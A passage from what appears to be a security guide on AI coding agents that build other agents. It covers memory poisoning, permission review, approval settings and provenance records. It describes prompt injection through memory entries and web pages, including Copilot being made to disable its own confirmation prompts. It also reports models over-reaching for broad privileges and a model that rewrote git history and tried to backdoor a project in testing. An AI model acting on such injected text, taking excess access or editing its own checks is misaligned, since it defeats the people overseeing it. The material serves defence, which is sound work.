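| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Almost everything got into memory, so the differences came mainly from retrieval and from what the model did afterwards. Graphiti, for example, could store the whole passage but return only short facts that omitted the instruction.

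An established team memory is probably safer than these figures suggest. In a test that mixed the four kinds of task and began with about 48 old conversations in memory, the agent obeyed the passage in at most 5.3% of later tasks, though with Memora it obeyed at least once in 45% of runs. Success on normal tasks hardly changed, but three of the five systems became worse at recalling the harmless conversations.

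The passage also spread, because when the agent acted on it, the record of that session could become another poisoned entry. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the original passage involved such a copy. For the tailored version, the range was 37% to 63%.

### Bad preferences and false facts

Harmful memory entries can come from ordinary users as well as attackers. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer asks a chat assistant to remember an insecure shortcut that is convenient for debugging. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok, storing one entry at a time and matching it to the task that followed. The share of vulnerable code rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and programming language. The entries had mixed effects on whether the code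 worked.

Users had little chance to notice. ChatGPT gave a security warning with 67% of its vulnerable answers when the preference was in the request itself. When the preference came from memory, it gave one with only 28%, and it mentioned the memory in 2.3% of all answers. The ChatGPT and Gemini tests date from summer 2025, so newer models may behave better.

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* found a much weaker effect with newer models and rule files that discouraged defensive checks. Across 36 tasks and three combinations of agent and model, the share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 points, with no consistent direction. These files gave general advice, whereas Chen, Cheng and colleagues named the exact insecure method for each task. Bad notes may therefore do much more harm when they are specific and match the next task than when they are vague.

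Karunanidhi tested false facts that contained no instruction, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. The attacker could write through an untrusted channel and knew which questions the agent would face. False entries making up 1.2% of the memory reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections let all 360 false entries through. A filter that processes only the text cannot check how many playlists the user has.

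### Controls on writing and retrieval

The most direct control is to stop a session from writing to lasting memory once it has read untrusted text. The harness should enforce this. Huang and colleagues found that a written warning often made the model less likely to store a malicious rule, but gave little protection once the rule was in memory.

Strictly applying the rule would stop most sessions from saving anything, since coding agents constantly read web pages and command output. The retailer could instead let these sessions propose memory entries, which the agent can't use until someone has reviewed them. GitHub's requirement for write access does not give the same protection, because an employee with that access may ask Copilot to work on an issue written by a stranger.

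Each entry also needs a source and a date, recorded by the harness, not the model. If the agent merges or rewrites entries, the result should keep the least trusted source and the oldest date. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that attackers can exploit trust scores based on wording, because a confident false statement scores well. Scores capped according to the entry's source resisted poisoning better.

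*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a memory system that uses an entry's source to help determine whether to keep it. With two to fifteen poisoned entries, no injections succeeded, compared with about 80% when the system did not use the source. The test used small models, and the protection weakened when the attacker could forge an entry's source.

A penalty on untrusted entries in search results can be too small or too large. The default penalty in Karunanidhi's own product had no measurable effect. A larger one raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% when most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the search returned none of them and accuracy fell to 4%. Coding agents learn much of what they know about a library from outside documentation, so a large penalty could keep them from finding much of the information they need.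 Karunanidhi suggests reserving some places in the search results for trusted entries, but has not built this.

The retailer can set stricter rules for using memory to authorize actions than for using it as information. *MemLineage* (2026) aims to block sensitive actions justified by untrusted memory while leaving the entries available for other uses. Under such a rule, the builder could use a note from a web page to format a message but not to write a permission policy.

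Separate stores for each project limit how far an entry can spread. In *MemoryDojo*, the hostile passage affected tasks outside the attacker's target area in four of the five systems, though less often than tasks inside it. GitHub uses a project's shared facts only in that project. Separate files are not enough if one account can write to all of them, as in Cisco's attack. With separate stores, the retailer's builder would also have to learn about the queue again for each new agent unless someone approved the entry for sharing.

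A reviewer should see each entry, its source and the code or document that supports it before the entry is shared. A model can screen out some bad entries first. The filters that Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested caught all 57 insecure preferences, but each preference openly named a bad practice. Filters are weaker against subtler entries. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing defences are much less effective against attacks that go beyond direct corruption, such as entries that do harm only in combination.

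Copilot's memories cite lines of code, so the agent can check a memory's claim against them. GitHub reports that when it planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines, agents consistently noticed and corrected them. A harder test would use memories that cite real lines supporting a bad practice. For example, if the refund agent's policy is already too broad, a memory that recommends the same policy for the next agent would pass the check.

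### What expiry prevents and what it costs

Suppose a bad entry gets past these controls, and the builder runs four tasks a day and retrieves the entry in 5% of them. Over 100 days, the entry reaches about 20 tasks (100 × 4 × 0.05). If entries expire after 30 days, it reaches about 6.

Expiry limits the number of affected tasks but is unlikely to prevent the first one. The chance that the entry reaches at least one of the 120 tasks in those 30 days is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. In *MemoryDojo*, only about a quarter of retrievals of the ordinary passage led to the attacker's action in four of the five systems. At that rate, the entry would do harm in about five tasks without expiry and one or two with it.

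The benefit depends on when the timer starts. GitHub deletes Copilot memories that go unused for 28 days, but the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses an entry. If every retrieval of the bad entry restarted the timer, the entry would have a 99.7% chance of surviving its first 28 days and would probably still reach close to 20 tasks. The retailer should count from the day the builder first wrote the entry and let only a person renew it. Copies should keep the original date, or the agent could renew a bad entry by restating it.

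Good entries also expire. One with the same pattern of use would lose 14 of its 20 uses unless the builder learned the fact again. How much this loss matters depends on how useful memory is. In GitHub's trial, developers merged 90% of Copilot's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not. But *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites VibeMemBench, a benchmark of memory for coding agents, in which 11 of 12 pairings did no better than having no memory.

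Losing old notes probably does little harm for most teams, and 30 days seems a reasonable default lifetime. The exception is knowledge that the agent rarely needs but would struggle to rediscover, such as why the queue rejects certain messages at the end of the financial year. Someone should move such facts into reviewed documentation, which does not expire.

### Returning to an earlier state

Removing a bad entry can be harder than adding it. According to VS Code's documentation, asking the agent to forget a Copilot memory stored on GitHub only downvotes it, and deleting it permanently requires a separate settings page. Correcting an entry is unreliable too. In tests by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, ChatGPT replaced an old preference only when the new one directly contradicted it, and Gemini kept both even then.

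The retailer therefore needs dated snapshots of the memory, stored where neither the agent nor any package it installs can change them. The snapshots should include the agent's settings, since Cisco's attack changed those as well. If someone discovers on day 70 that a bad entry arrived on day 40, the team can restore the snapshot from day 39 and add back later entries after review. This is safer than deleting only the bad entry, which could leave copies behind. With 30-day expiry, the original entry may be gone by day 70, and the snapshots may be the only evidence of what it contained.

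None of these experiments tested a full restoration, so it is unclear how often poisoned material would survive one. Restoring the memory also does not repair what the builder has already produced. At the rate in the example, the team would still need to check about six affected tasks from between day 40 and day 70.

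## Reviewing the privileges and deployment files that the agent writes

A false note in memory, a malicious rule file or an ordinary mistake can each lead the builder to write the same excessive permission into the refund agent's policy. A reviewer can spot the excessive permission without knowing what caused it, and the pull request is the retailer's last chance to remove it before a running program has that access.

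### Where a generated agent gets its powers

The permission policy is only one source of the refund agent's powers. If the retailer runs the agent on Amazon Web Services (AWS) with Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster, the reviewer has seven things to check.

| What the builder wrote | What to look for | What the refund agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud permissions | Wildcards, which stand for every action or resource that fits a pattern | Read one table and send to one queue |
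| Cluster roles | Rights over other programs or over stored passwords | None |
| Container settings | Administrator rights, or access to the host machine's files | Neither |
| Network exposure | Ports open to the internet, and unexpected outgoing connections | No incoming connections; outgoing ones to the database, queue and model |
| Secrets | Passwords written into files, and secrets the program can fetch | Only its own credentials |
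| Build workflows | Who can start them, and which credentials they hold | Enough to build and test this project |
| The agent's tools and data | Tools that accept any table or any recipient | One lookup tool and one sending tool, each with a fixed target |

Some of these settings grant more access than they appear to. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that the standard read-only role excludes secrets because they include other programs' credentials, and anyone who can read those credentials can act with those programs' rights. Leaving a line out can also grant access. If a deployment file names no account, Kubernetes runs the program under a default account, with any permissions someone has given that account for other purposes.

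### Comparing what the job needs with what the files grant

The review can follow four steps, and a program can do most of the first three.

1. Derive the needed permissions from the approved specification. For the refund agent, this is the form that lists its tables, its queue and its other permissions.
2. Calculate what the generated files actually grant, including anything the agent's account gets from the template, existing groups or default settings.
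3. Compare the two lists in both directions.
4. Block every permission that appears only in the files, unless someone entitled to grant it gives a reason.

The list of needed permissions must not come from the builder's code. If an injected instruction made the builder add a function that reads the payments table, the code would need access to that table, and a policy derived from the code would appear to match it perfectly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a research system that derives the list from a free-text request instead, but warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated one may ask for too much.

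The refund agent needs one read action on one database table. If the database service offers 60 actions and the retailer has 25 tables, a policy with wildcards for both grants 60 × 25 = 1,500 pairs of action and table, of which 1,499 are unnecessary. If the builder narrows only the actions, 25 pairs remain, and if it narrows only the tables, 60 remain. The wildcard policy also expands without anyone editing it when the retailer adds a table, so a 26th table would bring the total to 1,560 pairs.

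The count measures how broad a policy is, not how dangerous it is. Permission to read the payments table adds only one pair but could do more harm than permission to read 20 tables of product descriptions.

Narrower wildcards are easier to miss. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a request to let developers read project files. A model might grant access to everything whose name begins with "project-" instead of only the contents of "project-data". At the retailer, a wildcard meant for the refunds table could also match a table that holds customers' bank details for refunds.

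The comparison should also show missing permissions, because an agent that lacks one will fail, and the builder may respond by granting far more than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that they chose more powerful tools than their tasks required much more often after a tool had failed. The study did not test policy writing, but a permission error during a build could have the same effect. The builder should report such an error and wait for someone to correct the form instead of widening the policy until the program works.

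Some direct evidence shows that comparing requested access with declared access works against an attack. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text injected into a web page led a browser agent to approve access that its task had never mentioned. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the comparison reduced successful attacks from 30 out of 30 to 0 out of 30. Runs whose task authorised the access still finished normally. A consent page that asked the agent to review the details first made no difference. The test was small, and it relied on someone having declared the right access beforehand, which many companies would find harder than making the comparison.

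### How often generated files grant too much

Infrastructure as code refers to deployment files that a program such as Terraform reads to create the servers, networks and permissions they describe. Several studies have measured security problems in model-written files of this kind. None of the studies in this part planted hostile text, so their rates reflect ordinary errors and, in some cases, output that followed a bad request.

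*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) is the most useful of these because it includes a human baseline. Shaw gave 100 deployment tasks to nine models in 12 configurations, then ran three security scanners on the 1,196 resulting files and on 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, every configuration produced between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource (one declared item, such as a server or a storage bucket) as people did.

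Part of this gap comes from the tasks. By Shaw's classification, 52 of the 100 explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a server with remote login open to the internet. Without those tasks, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. Only 15 tasks left security entirely to the model. On these, Shaw measured 4.01 times the human rate, but an outside auditor who classified the tasks differently got 2.50. The study therefore shows that generated files had more problems, but not how models behave when nobody mentions security.

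The gap was 4.9-fold for files with a single resource and no longer statistically significant for files with 20 or more. Shaw notes that people probably review short files least carefully. This would be a problem for the retailer, whose refund policy is only a few lines long. But Shaw's program undercounted resources in two of the four file formats, so it may have put some larger generated files among the smallest and exaggerated the gap there.

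Shaw's figures also cover much more than excess permissions. Of the 38,803 findings, at least 2,849 concerned identity and access, and 4,554 concerned networking, but 27,111 fitted no clear category.

Asking for security helps some models a great deal. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, gave seven models 17 AWS tasks and scanned the valid files with two tools, Trivy and Checkov. Without security instructions, files from the three large commercial models never passed Checkov and passed Trivy only 11 times in total. With instructions that named the exact checks, the pass rates were:

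| Model | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (version 4.5, according to the study's settings) | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.4% | 1.4% |

The files are less insecure than the low Checkov pass rates suggest. Two of the most common failures were for storage that had no copy in another region and storage that sent no event notifications, which many projects don't need. A company should therefore choose which rules can block a deployment. A valid file can still be insecure. One open model, WizardCoder-33B, wrote valid Terraform 77.8% of the time, but none of its files passed Checkov.

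In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026), 44% of ChatGPT's scripts and 34% of Gemini's contained security weaknesses without a warning, even though the prompts asked for secure code. The researchers based the tasks on insecure scripts from GitHub, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for typical requests.

People also grant more privileges than needed. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found wildcard permissions in 184 real applications, or 23.3% of its sample. Only 6.6% gave each function its own policy, as recommended. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a study that found administrator rights granted by default in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it surveyed.

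An agent can choose too much access even when a narrower option is available. *FORTIS* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that models often respond to a request about several items by using a tool that covers all items, when they could handle the items one at a time. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing and it tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the action. Newer models may overreach less often. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 overreached less than 10% of the time.

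An attack may be much harder to detect than these errors. A model that makes a mistake tends to write a wildcard, which scanners recognise. An attacker could instead get the builder to add a correctly written permission to read only the payments table. A scanner that looks for bad patterns would not flag this permission, but comparing it with the approved form would reveal it.

### What automated checks can prove

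Most scanners look for settings that are usually dangerous. For example, one of Aqua Security's rules flags Kubernetes roles that could let their holder gain further rights. Such rules run quickly and need no knowledge of the project, but without that knowledge they cannot determine whether the refund agent needs access to a particular table.

Automated reasoning can go further by comparing everything that two policies allow. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) explains how a program translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A solver then searches for a request that only the generated policy allows, and for one that only the reference policy allows.

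| A request only *G* allows | A request only *R* allows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None exists | None exists | The policies allow the same requests |
| Exists | None exists | The generated policy is broader |
| None exists | Exists | The generated policy is narrower |
| Exists | Exists | Neither policy contains the other |

The last result is easy to overlook. A generated policy may omit the refunds table and include the payments table, so the agent fails at its job and also exposes data. When Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-4 loose descriptions of 47 policies, most of its versions fell into this category, and inspection showed that they were too broad. When the descriptions followed a fixed, structured format, most of the results were more precise. GPT-4 is an old model, but the finding supports giving the builder a completed form instead of a paragraph.

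AWS sells policy checks based on automated reasoning. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, they can determine whether a changed policy grants new access, whether a policy allows specified access, and whether it could make a resource public. AWS notes elsewhere that the checks also work on Terraform plans, so a company can run them before deployment.

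Such a proof covers every possible request, whereas a test can try only some of them. But a check for new access finds only access that the reference policy doesn't already grant. If the retailer compares the delivery-status agent's policy with an older policy that already grants 1,500 pairs, a new policy with the same wildcards will pass. The retailer should instead write the reference policy from the approved form.

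The checks also can't establish that a permission is necessary or that the code will use it properly. Access can come from a policy the checks never received, so the reviewer first has to work out everything the agent's account can do.

Builders can use scanner results to correct their files. When Vargas and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its scan results and asked for a revision, its Trivy pass rate rose from 17.7% to 61.4%. *TerraProbe* warns of deceptive fixes, which remove the finding without making the file trustworthy. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence when the builder has revised the file to pass that scanner. So the comparison with the form should come after the final revision.

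### The ceiling rule

A generated agent must not receive more authority than its requester is allowed to delegate, which can differ from the access the requester has. The retailer's database administrator can probably read all 25 tables but may have no right to give a program that access. A product manager may have no database account but still be entitled to request an agent that reads refunds, if the owner of the refund data has agreed to such requests.

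If the head of payments requests the refund agent and adds access to the payments table, the request may be within the ceiling and still exceed what the agent needs. The retailer therefore has to check the request against both the ceiling and the agent's needs.

The builder's own limits don't enforce this rule, so the cloud platform has to do so when someone creates the new agent's account.

On AWS, a company can do this with a permissions boundary, which limits what an account or role can do but grants no permissions itself. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, the account or role can perform only the actions that both its own policy and its boundary allow. Suppose the retailer's boundary for customer-service agents allows them to read three tables. If the builder gives the refund agent the wildcard policy, the agent ends up with three pairs instead of 1,500. It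 still needs only one of them, but the potential damage is much smaller.

AWS's documentation shows how to delegate creating users safely. In its example, an administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users, but only with a particular boundary attached. If Zhang leaves out the boundary, AWS rejects the request. María also denies Zhang permission to change or remove the boundary. At the retailer, the system that deploys generated agents would be in Zhang's position.

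In this example, Zhang can create a user who can open storage that Zhang cannot. AWS says María is in effect trusting Zhang with that storage. The boundary thus enforces the limit María chose, which may differ from Zhang's own access. Someone at the retailer still has to decide which boundary each requester may use.

Boundaries also have gaps. An AWS resource, such as a stored password, can have its own policy that gives a user access even if the user's boundary doesn't mention passwords. Roles, which programs commonly use, are better protected, but a grant to a particular session of a role can still bypass the boundary. An explicit denial closes these gaps, because AWS refuses a request if any applicable policy denies it. The retailer's boundary should therefore explicitly deny access to the payments table and to other programs' secrets.

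AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes using permissions boundaries in a situation much like that of a builder of agents. Someone with temporary access to an account creates roles that remain after the access expires. The temporary permissions restrict what that person can do during the session, and the boundary restricts what the roles can do.

Kubernetes enforces a stricter version of the rule by default. Someone can create or change a role only if they already have all the permissions in it, over at least the same part of the cluster. The same limit applies to assigning an existing role to an account. An administrator can make exceptions by granting the permissions "escalate", for creating or changing roles, and "bind", for assigning them. Aqua Security's rule checks for both.

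This protects the retailer only if the account that submits the role has limited permissions. Kubernetes checks that account's permissions, and the account is usually the deployment system's. If the deployment system has administrator rights over the whole cluster, it can create any role the builder writes, no matter who asked for the agent. The deployment system should therefore have only the permissions that generated agents may receive, plus those it needs to start them.

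### Keeping the agent away from its own approval settings

A limit on an agent's privileges is useless if the agent can raise it. In 2025, a flaw in GitHub Copilot let it write to its own configuration, which included a setting that turned off requests for confirmation. According to Maloyan and Namiot, nobody had treated that setting as sensitive. Injected text could therefore make Copilot change the setting and then run commands without asking the user.

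The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of this flaw (CVE-2025-53773), rates its severity 7.8 out of 10 and lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 as fixed. The day after publication, CISA listed no known exploitation. Since Microsoft's fix in August 2025, automatic approval takes effect only if the user explicitly turns it on.

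The related editor Visual Studio Code added protections the following month, described in *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). Its agent now asks before editing certain sensitive files, including those in common system folders or outside the project. The developers had also noticed that users were turning on automatic approval for everything without thinking about the consequences. They added a warning and renamed the setting so that everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again.

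The same problem can arise with any file that controls the review. If the retailer keeps the approved form, the boundary and the checking program in the refund project, one pull request could add the payments table to both the policy and the form, and the comparison would find no difference. The retailer should keep these files where the builder cannot write to them, and the comparison workflow should load them from there.

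### When to ask a person

Human approval is a weak control if people have to give it often. Anthropic reports that in the test where paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The company also reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

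In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The survey also covered changes to deployment and production settings. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior, so the true rates among developers could be higher or lower.

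Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who did not (43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. More warnings are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

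The information in an approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those users probably just preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure security review. But the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a proposal they can understand as a whole. Wu and colleagues likewise found that developers who inspected code diffs were less likely to approve changes to deployment settings without reading them.

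The retailer should therefore ask people to make only a few decisions and describe each by its effect, such as "the refund agent will be able to read the payments table". It can use an automated comparison for the rest.

| Change in the pull request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Access stays the same or shrinks | The automated comparison approves it |
| Public access to customer data, administrator rights, or the right to grant rights | The automated check refuses it |
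| A new table, queue or outside destination | The owner of the data |
| Permission to change or delete customer records | The owner of the data |
| New secrets or credentials for a build workflow | Whoever is responsible for the build system |
| A change to the checks, the boundary or the approval settings | Someone outside the requesting team, in a separate pull request |

If the builder opens 200 pull requests a month and ten of them extend access, people have ten access decisions to make instead of 200. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) similarly suggests automatically approving policies that meet the company's standards and inspecting the rest more closely. Despite its favourable results for auto mode, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

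Automatic approval covers only access, so someone still has to review the refund agent's code and instructions.

The comparison will not catch an unnecessary permission that someone approved by mistake, because it is already on the approved form. AWS's Access Analyzer can help later because it also reports unused access, according to its product page. If the refund agent has not used a permission for several months, the agent's owner should find out why before removing it, since some jobs run only at the end of the financial year.

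## Recording where each artefact came from and tracing a compromise

A company may learn only months after a review that a template, package or memory entry was hostile. By then the builder may have used it in many projects. The finished files may be little help in finding them all, because the builder rewrites a template's text as it works. The retailer therefore needs a provenance record, which lists the inputs, model, tools and approvals behind each artefact.

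### What the record has to contain

For any file, the record should show which specification, template, memory entries, packages, model and tools went into it, and who approved it. The record must also be searchable by input, so that someone who knows of one bad template version can list every file made with it. As an example of the problem without a record, DevGuard's *Provenance Tracking* describes a container labelled v1.2 that may or may not include yesterday's fix, because the label doesn't show whether the container was built before or after it.

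For the refund agent, the record could have these fields:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Output | Each file's path and hash, the pull request, and where the finished agent is running |
| Specification | Ticket number, author, and hashes of the ticket and the approved form |
| Template, rule files and skills | Name, version and hash of each |
| Memory | Identifier and hash of each entry the builder retrieved |
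| Outside text | Web address or command, time, and a hash of what came back |
| Dependencies | Hash of the lockfile and a list of everything in the finished container |
| Model and harness | Exact versions and settings, including which model answered each request |
| Tools | Each call, its arguments, and whether the harness allowed it |
| Credentials | Identifier, scope and expiry date, never the value |
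| Approvals | Who approved, when, and a hash of exactly what they approved |
| Earlier version | A link to the record of the file that this one replaced |

Hashes let the company compare inputs without copying them into the record. But nobody can turn a hash back into text, so the company also has to keep a copy of anything that may disappear, such as a web page, in a separate store with tighter access.

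The hash of a long random key reveals practically nothing about the key, but a thief can recover a short password or a card number by hashing every possibility and comparing the results. The table therefore lists an identifier for each credential. Tool output also needs secrets removed before storage, since a failed command may print a password in its error message.

### Existing standards for software builds

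Many software projects already sign records of their builds, and the retailer can use the same standards when it turns the refund agent's source files into a container. In-toto provides a common format for attestations, which are signed statements about how an artefact was made. Each ties its claims to the hash of a particular file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) recommends what the claims about a build should cover, such as the source commit (a saved state of the project), the build instructions and the service that ran them.

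According to Patch Day Alert, Sigstore accepts a token that identifies the build job, issues a short-lived certificate tied to the repository, branch and workflow file, and signs the attestation. The retailer then has no permanent signing key that a thief could steal. Sigstore can also record the signature in a public log, though a company that wants to keep its repository names private can run its own log.

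A software bill of materials lists the components of the finished product. The lockfile covers the project's own packages, but a bill of materials for the whole container also includes the operating system's packages. When somebody reports a vulnerable package, the retailer can search these lists to find the agents that contain it.

| Standard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
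| In-toto | Which file the claims refer to | Whether the claims are true |
| SLSA build provenance | Which service built the container, from which commit | How anyone came to write the code in that commit |
| Sigstore | Which build job signed the attestation | Whether an attacker controlled the job |
| Bill of materials | Which components the container includes | Whether they are safe |

SLSA's levels describe how hard it is to forge a build record. In SLSA's summary, the first level requires only an attestation, which helps with documentation and honest mistakes. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the attestation, and the third requires that service to be hardened to give strong protection against tampering. The retailer needs at least the second level, because a builder that controls its own workspace could write anything in a first-level record.

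SLSA 1.2 added a separate track for source code. Its second level covers the history and provenance of changes, and its third requires organisations to enforce technical controls continuously. This could help the retailer show that nobody merged code without the required review.

These records affect what runs only if the deployment system checks them. Before starting the refund agent, the system should compare the container's hash with the one in the attestation, verify the signature, and confirm that the repository, branch and build service are the expected ones.

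### What a model's involvement adds

SLSA's build provenance starts from a commit. The company can ask a person why they wrote a line, but if the builder wrote the code, the company needs a second signed record of how the builder generated the commit, with hashes of the text the model received and the files it produced.

The company cannot verify this second record by repeating the work. In an ordinary build, a second machine can sometimes produce an identical container from the same commit, which is strong evidence that the first machine's build record is accurate. But a model may write a different permission policy from the same ticket on a second run, so a mismatch does not show that the record is wrong. The model's developer may also have withdrawn that version of the model by the time anyone investigates. The harness therefore has to store a hash of the output when the model produces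 it.

Even a complete record of what the model read does not show which passage caused a particular line of code. If the builder read a hostile web page and an old insecure function in the same session, either could have caused a flaw in the refund agent.

Reruns can help show whether the suspect page caused the flaw. In an isolated environment, the team could run the same task 20 times with the page and 20 times without it. If the flaw appeared in 14 runs with the page and none without, the page would be the likely cause. If it appeared about equally often in both, the team should look elsewhere. This works only if the company has kept the other inputs and can still use the same model.

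### Standards for recording AI-written code

Several groups proposed formats for such records in 2026. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), published in January, records which lines of a file came from a person, an AI system or both. It can also record the model, the tool, the commit and a link to the conversation. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) rated the format "Assess" and noted that existing tools show that a line changed but not whether a person or an AI system changed it.

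Agent Trace is useful for attribution but records too little for investigating an attack. The model, tool and commit are optional, and the smallest valid example records little more than that an AI system wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. It has no dedicated fields for templates, memory entries or approvals, though developers can add their own. The content hashes in its examples use MurmurHash, which helps to find code that has moved but isn't designed to resist forgery, so the retailer should use a cryptographic hash instead.

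*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed record of the whole session, including messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning, system events and the files the agent changed. This is much closer to what an investigator needs, although any recorded reasoning may still be an unreliable account of why the model acted. The proposal is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and has not been adopted as a standard.

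TRACE, which the Linux Foundation announced in August, addresses another weakness, that someone may have altered the program that writes the record. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, TRACE uses the processor's security features to produce evidence of which software ran, under which policies and with which tools. OPAQUE, which developed it, sells this kind of protected computing. The specification could help a company that doesn't trust its cloud provider, but it wouldn't reveal that an approved template was malicious.

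The retailer can store its own fields now, without waiting for one of these formats to become standard. It can sign them as in-toto attestations and convert them later. Saving the inputs matters more than choosing a format, because the retailer can't reconstruct a memory entry it didn't save.

### Keeping the record fit for an audit

The harness and the build service, not the model, should write the record. They should store it under an account that the agent cannot use, in a system that allows new entries but not edits or deletions. Birkholz and colleagues recommend write-once storage for archived logs.

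A hash chain reveals later changes to a log. Each entry includes a hash of its own contents and the previous entry's hash, written hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where eᵢ is entry i and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41's hash. To hide the change, they would have to recompute all 61 hashes from entry 40 onwards.

Someone who controls the whole log could do that in a moment, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter, valid chain. The company should therefore regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the team. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) proposes an independent custodian for agents' records, with checks on the hash chain, the order of events and missing entries. These checks still can't reveal an action the harness never logged.

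A record can also break when developers combine several commits into one before merging, as they often do. The combined commit gets a new identifier, so a record that refers only to an old one may no longer match any commit. Agent Trace leaves this problem to implementers. The retailer can tie each record to the file's contents and the pull request as well as the commit, archive the original commits, and deny the builder permission to rewrite shared history. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that a model rewrote a branch's history during a test.

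When the builder regenerates a file, the new record should link to the old one rather than replace it. An investigator may need to know what code the refund agent was running in March, even if the retailer has regenerated it twice since.

Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, which meets the most common requirement among the rules they compared, but that is too short for an agent that runs for three years. The retailer could keep the compact record for as long as the agent runs and for a year afterwards, and delete full transcripts sooner because they may contain customers' complaints. IETF slides on a related format describe removing one entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace. If the signature covers a list of the entries' hashes, the remaining entries can still be verified.

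### Why a valid attestation does not show that a package is safe

A malicious package can carry an accurate attestation. npm's Trusted Publishing feature lets maintainers release packages from an approved GitHub workflow without storing a long-lived password, and npm automatically attaches a provenance attestation to each release. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Bloom Security found in this feature.

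Npm identified the approved repository by its name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an outsider could claim the old name and publish a new version of the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if nobody had yet published the package from the approved repository, because npm started using the permanent number after the first release.

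Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. It tested the full attack on a package of its own, and the resulting release had a valid attestation that correctly named the attacker's repository as the place where it was built. The release would have passed a check of the repository's name, but a check of the repository's permanent number could have exposed the change of owner, so the retailer should record both.

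Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new Trusted Publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, told Zorz that it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. The exposed packages averaged only several hundred downloads a month, so most were probably minor.

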